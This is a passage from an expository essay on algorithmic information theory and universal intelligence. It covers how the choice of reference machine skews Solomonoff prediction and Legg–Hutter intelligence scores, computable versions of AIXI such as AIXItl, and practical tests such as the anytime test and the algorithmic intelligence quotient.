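A large finite range is still enough to show the difference between a table and a method. For numbers of up to 100 digits, the multiplication table would need 10^200 entries, while the method still takes 800 bits. Choi himself says that a sufficiently large n is enough in practice. Short descriptions therefore still matter under Lloyd's limits, because a finite universe has no room for most of the tables that could replace them.

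### Small cases and the choice of machine

Even idealised Solomonoff induction is of little use when the data are short, because the additive constant in K can be larger than every other term. For example, we can build two machines, A and B, from an ordinary universal machine U. Each first reads ten bits of input and, if all ten are 0, runs the rest on U. Otherwise, A prints 010101… forever, while B prints 01010101 and then only 1s. Both machines are universal, and a program for U needs only ten extra bits to run on either.

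Suppose the data so far are 01010101. The probability that a random input does not begin with ten 0s is 1,023/1,024. The universal semimeasure defined by A therefore assigns a probability of more than 0.999 to the next bit being 0, and the one defined by B assigns more than 0.999 to it being 1, although the data fit both predictions perfectly.

If the next bit is 0, B's predictor loses at least about ten bits at that step, and its forecasts match U's from then on. An extra loss of ten bits is trivial over a million bits of data, but assigning probability 1/2 to each of the first nine bits would have lost only nine. The constant also doesn't determine when the loss occurs. A machine like B could print the alternating pattern for a million bits before changing to 1s, and its predictor would then give the wrong bit a high probability even after a million bits of evidence.

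A lemma of Leike and Hutter generalises the example. A mixture of any universal prior with any computable measure P is still universal, however small the universal prior's share. If that share is 0.001 and P's is 0.999, the mixture's probability for each string of, say, 1,000 bits is within 0.001 of P's. Universality therefore barely restricts the probabilities of strings of any one length.

#### Rigged intelligence scores

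The choice of machine can also decide which agents count as intelligent. Hibbard constructs a universal machine on which the one-bit program 1 computes a chosen environment, while every program for any other environment begins with eleven 0s. An agent's universal intelligence is then half its reward in the chosen environment plus a term smaller than 0.001. If that environment is chess, Deep Blue scores much higher than the simple learner that Legg and Hutter ranked above it.

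Leike and Hutter give 0.999 of the weight to an environment in which the agent's first action leads to a reward of either 1 forever or 0 forever. Every agent then scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on that one uninformed choice. They also prove that an AIXI built on one universal machine can score almost the minimum on a measure built on another. Conversely, every computable agent, including one that does nothing, scores almost the maximum on a measure built on some universal machine.

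Requiring only Pareto optimality avoids the choice of machine, but Leike and Hutter show that every agent meets this standard. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Whenever a rival acts differently from the agent, some computable environment rewards the agent's choice forever and punishes the rival's.

The problem is worse for an agent with a finite lifetime. Suppose the agent has two actions and cares only about its first 100 steps. Leike and Hutter build a universal machine that reads 100 random bits at the start of every program and uses them to decide, at each step, whether to swap the agent's two actions before passing them to the environment. The agent's actions then seem to it to have no effect on what it observes, so every policy is optimal. Programs for the original machine become only 100 bits longer, which is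 enough to cover every step the agent cares about.

These machines are obviously contrived, and researchers have looked for a criterion that excludes them. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt by Markus Müller, who treated the lengths of the programs that universal machines use to simulate one another as probabilities of moving between machines. He looked for a stable distribution over the machines, but none exists. One could instead admit only machines that a reference machine can simulate with a short program, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* objects that someone must then choose the reference machine.

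### Fixing the machine by what the observer knows

An observer who treats all possibilities as equally likely learns nothing. Ebtekar and colleagues give an example with functions from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same set. Suppose we know that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. There are 19^16 functions that fit, and each of the 19 possible values of f(0) occurs in the same number of them. The same counting argument applies to whole problems, so past success at learning justifies a preference for f(x) = x only if the observer already expects new problems to resemble old ones.

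Their answer is to base the preference on what the observer can access, which is why they add the extra tape to U. They call the information on this tape, q, the observer's information vantage point. For example, the length of a description of *Hamlet* depends on this information. A person with no other resources needs the whole play, someone with a decompression program needs only a compressed file, and someone who has memorised the play needs only its title.

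The tape can supply an agent with initial knowledge, which addresses a familiar weakness of agents that begin with none. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) remarks that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI, since a system built with knowledge of roads would drive better.

With the tape, the bound that Ebtekar and colleagues prove on M's extra log loss against a rival gains a second term. Let p be the rival's code and x the data. The extra loss of M with access to q is at most

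(what p adds to q about x) − (what q adds to p about x) + a constant

Each quantity in brackets is the number of bits M would save on x if it had the additional information. Suppose the rival's code contains a long driving record that the observer also has. Suppose also that the observer has maps the rival lacks, which would save 500 bits. The first term is then about zero and the second is 500, so M with access to q must beat the rival by at least 500 bits, less the constant.

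The constant depends only on U, but the choice of U still matters for short data. On machine B, a program must begin with ten 0s before it can read the tape, so after 01010101 B still assigns a probability above 0.999 to a 1, whatever the tape contains. Ebtekar and colleagues note that one can choose U to keep the constants small, and the reply works only with such a choice of U.

The bound also concerns prediction, not action. Leike and Hutter apply the dogmatic prior, which gives high weight to the possibility that leaving a chosen policy brings zero reward, to an agent that earns a reward for each bit it guesses correctly. If the policy gets only one bit in three right, AIXI still follows it and does worse than random guessing. Information on the tape would help such an agent only if it also reduced the weight given to that possibility.

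### Versions that a computer can run

Hutter's own computable version of AIXI, AIXItl, limits the length of programs to l bits and their running time to t steps per action. It excludes slower programs, whereas the speed priors only give them less weight. Each remaining program proposes an action and estimates the reward it will earn. AIXItl searches for proofs of limited length and uses only programs that it has proved never overestimate their reward. It then takes the action with the highest estimate. Hutter proved that AIXItl does at least as well as any agent within these limits whose estimates have such a proof.

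AIXItl takes on the order of t · 2^l steps for each action, in addition to the initial search for proofs. For 100-bit programs and a million steps each, that is about 10^36 steps per action. For 380-bit programs with the same step limit, a single action would take more than 10^120 operations, Lloyd's upper limit for the entire history of the universe. AIXItl is computable, but it is no more usable than AIXI except with tiny programs.

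#### The anytime intelligence test

In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) wanted a test that could score any person, animal or machine, however slow or fast. The examiner should be able to stop the test at any time, with more time giving a more accurate score. Legg and Hutter's measure does not allow this because it puts no limit on the number of environments or on the time an agent spends in each.

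Hernández-Orallo and Dowe replace Kolmogorov complexity K with a computable measure and keep only environments that respond immediately and can tell agents apart. The environments must also be balanced in their expected score, so that the examiner can sensibly combine the results. Complex environments count for more than in Legg and Hutter's measure, and the test adjusts their difficulty to the agent's level as it runs. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe call this the first general and feasible test of intelligence. They give five examples of suitable classes of environments, ranging from very simple inference problems to games.

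Later experiments by a group that included both of them compared people with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns from experience how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. The environments had only three, six or nine states, with random connections between them and rewards that moved along a fixed random path. People did no better than the algorithm. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, suspect this is because algorithms are better suited than people to simple random patterns. If so, the result reflects the choice of environments more than any general ability.

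#### The algorithmic intelligence quotient

Legg and Veness stay closer to the original formula. Their algorithmic intelligence quotient (AIQ) avoids calculating K by choosing programs at random, one bit at a time. Short programs come up more often, so they have more influence, and there is no need to find the shortest program for an environment. By contrast, an earlier test that did measure complexity had to run more than two trillion programs to find the complexity of one 15-symbol program.

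Legg and Veness wrote their test environments in BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols, to which they added an instruction for random choices. Because some programs never halt, they discarded any that took more than 1,000 steps to respond to an action. About 90% of programs stayed within the limit. They also discarded programs that never read the agent's actions or never produced output, and replaced Legg and Hutter's cap on total reward with trials of a fixed length. They ran each program twice, once with the sign of its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would have an expected score of zero.

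They tested most agents on 10,000 sampled programs. In trials of 100,000 steps, the agents ranked as they had expected. An agent that only tracked the average reward of each action scored above the random agent, three versions of Q-learning scored higher, and MC-AIXI came first. MC-AIXI approximates AIXI by predicting from a limited number of recent events and planning with random simulations. More simulations consistently raised its score, but a longer memory seemed to stop helping beyond a depth of eight. MC-AIXI learned slowly and lost its lead in shorter trials.

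We can learn little about rare environments from a sample of this size. One with a probability of one in a million would probably never come up. Before Legg and Veness adjusted the sampling to reduce random error, programs of ten symbols or fewer made up almost 40% of the environments. Legg and Veness found the shortest ones not very interesting, but by a length of about 30 symbols, many environments looked incomprehensible to them.

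Legg and Veness regard dependence on the reference machine as perhaps the most worrying problem with the measure. They considered using a machine that resembles the real world, so that each kind of problem would be as common in the test as in life, but it would have been much harder to build. Changing the number of symbols on BF's tape, the order of observations and rewards, or the time limit did not change the results qualitatively. However, these are all small changes to a single machine, and Legg and Veness tried no other.
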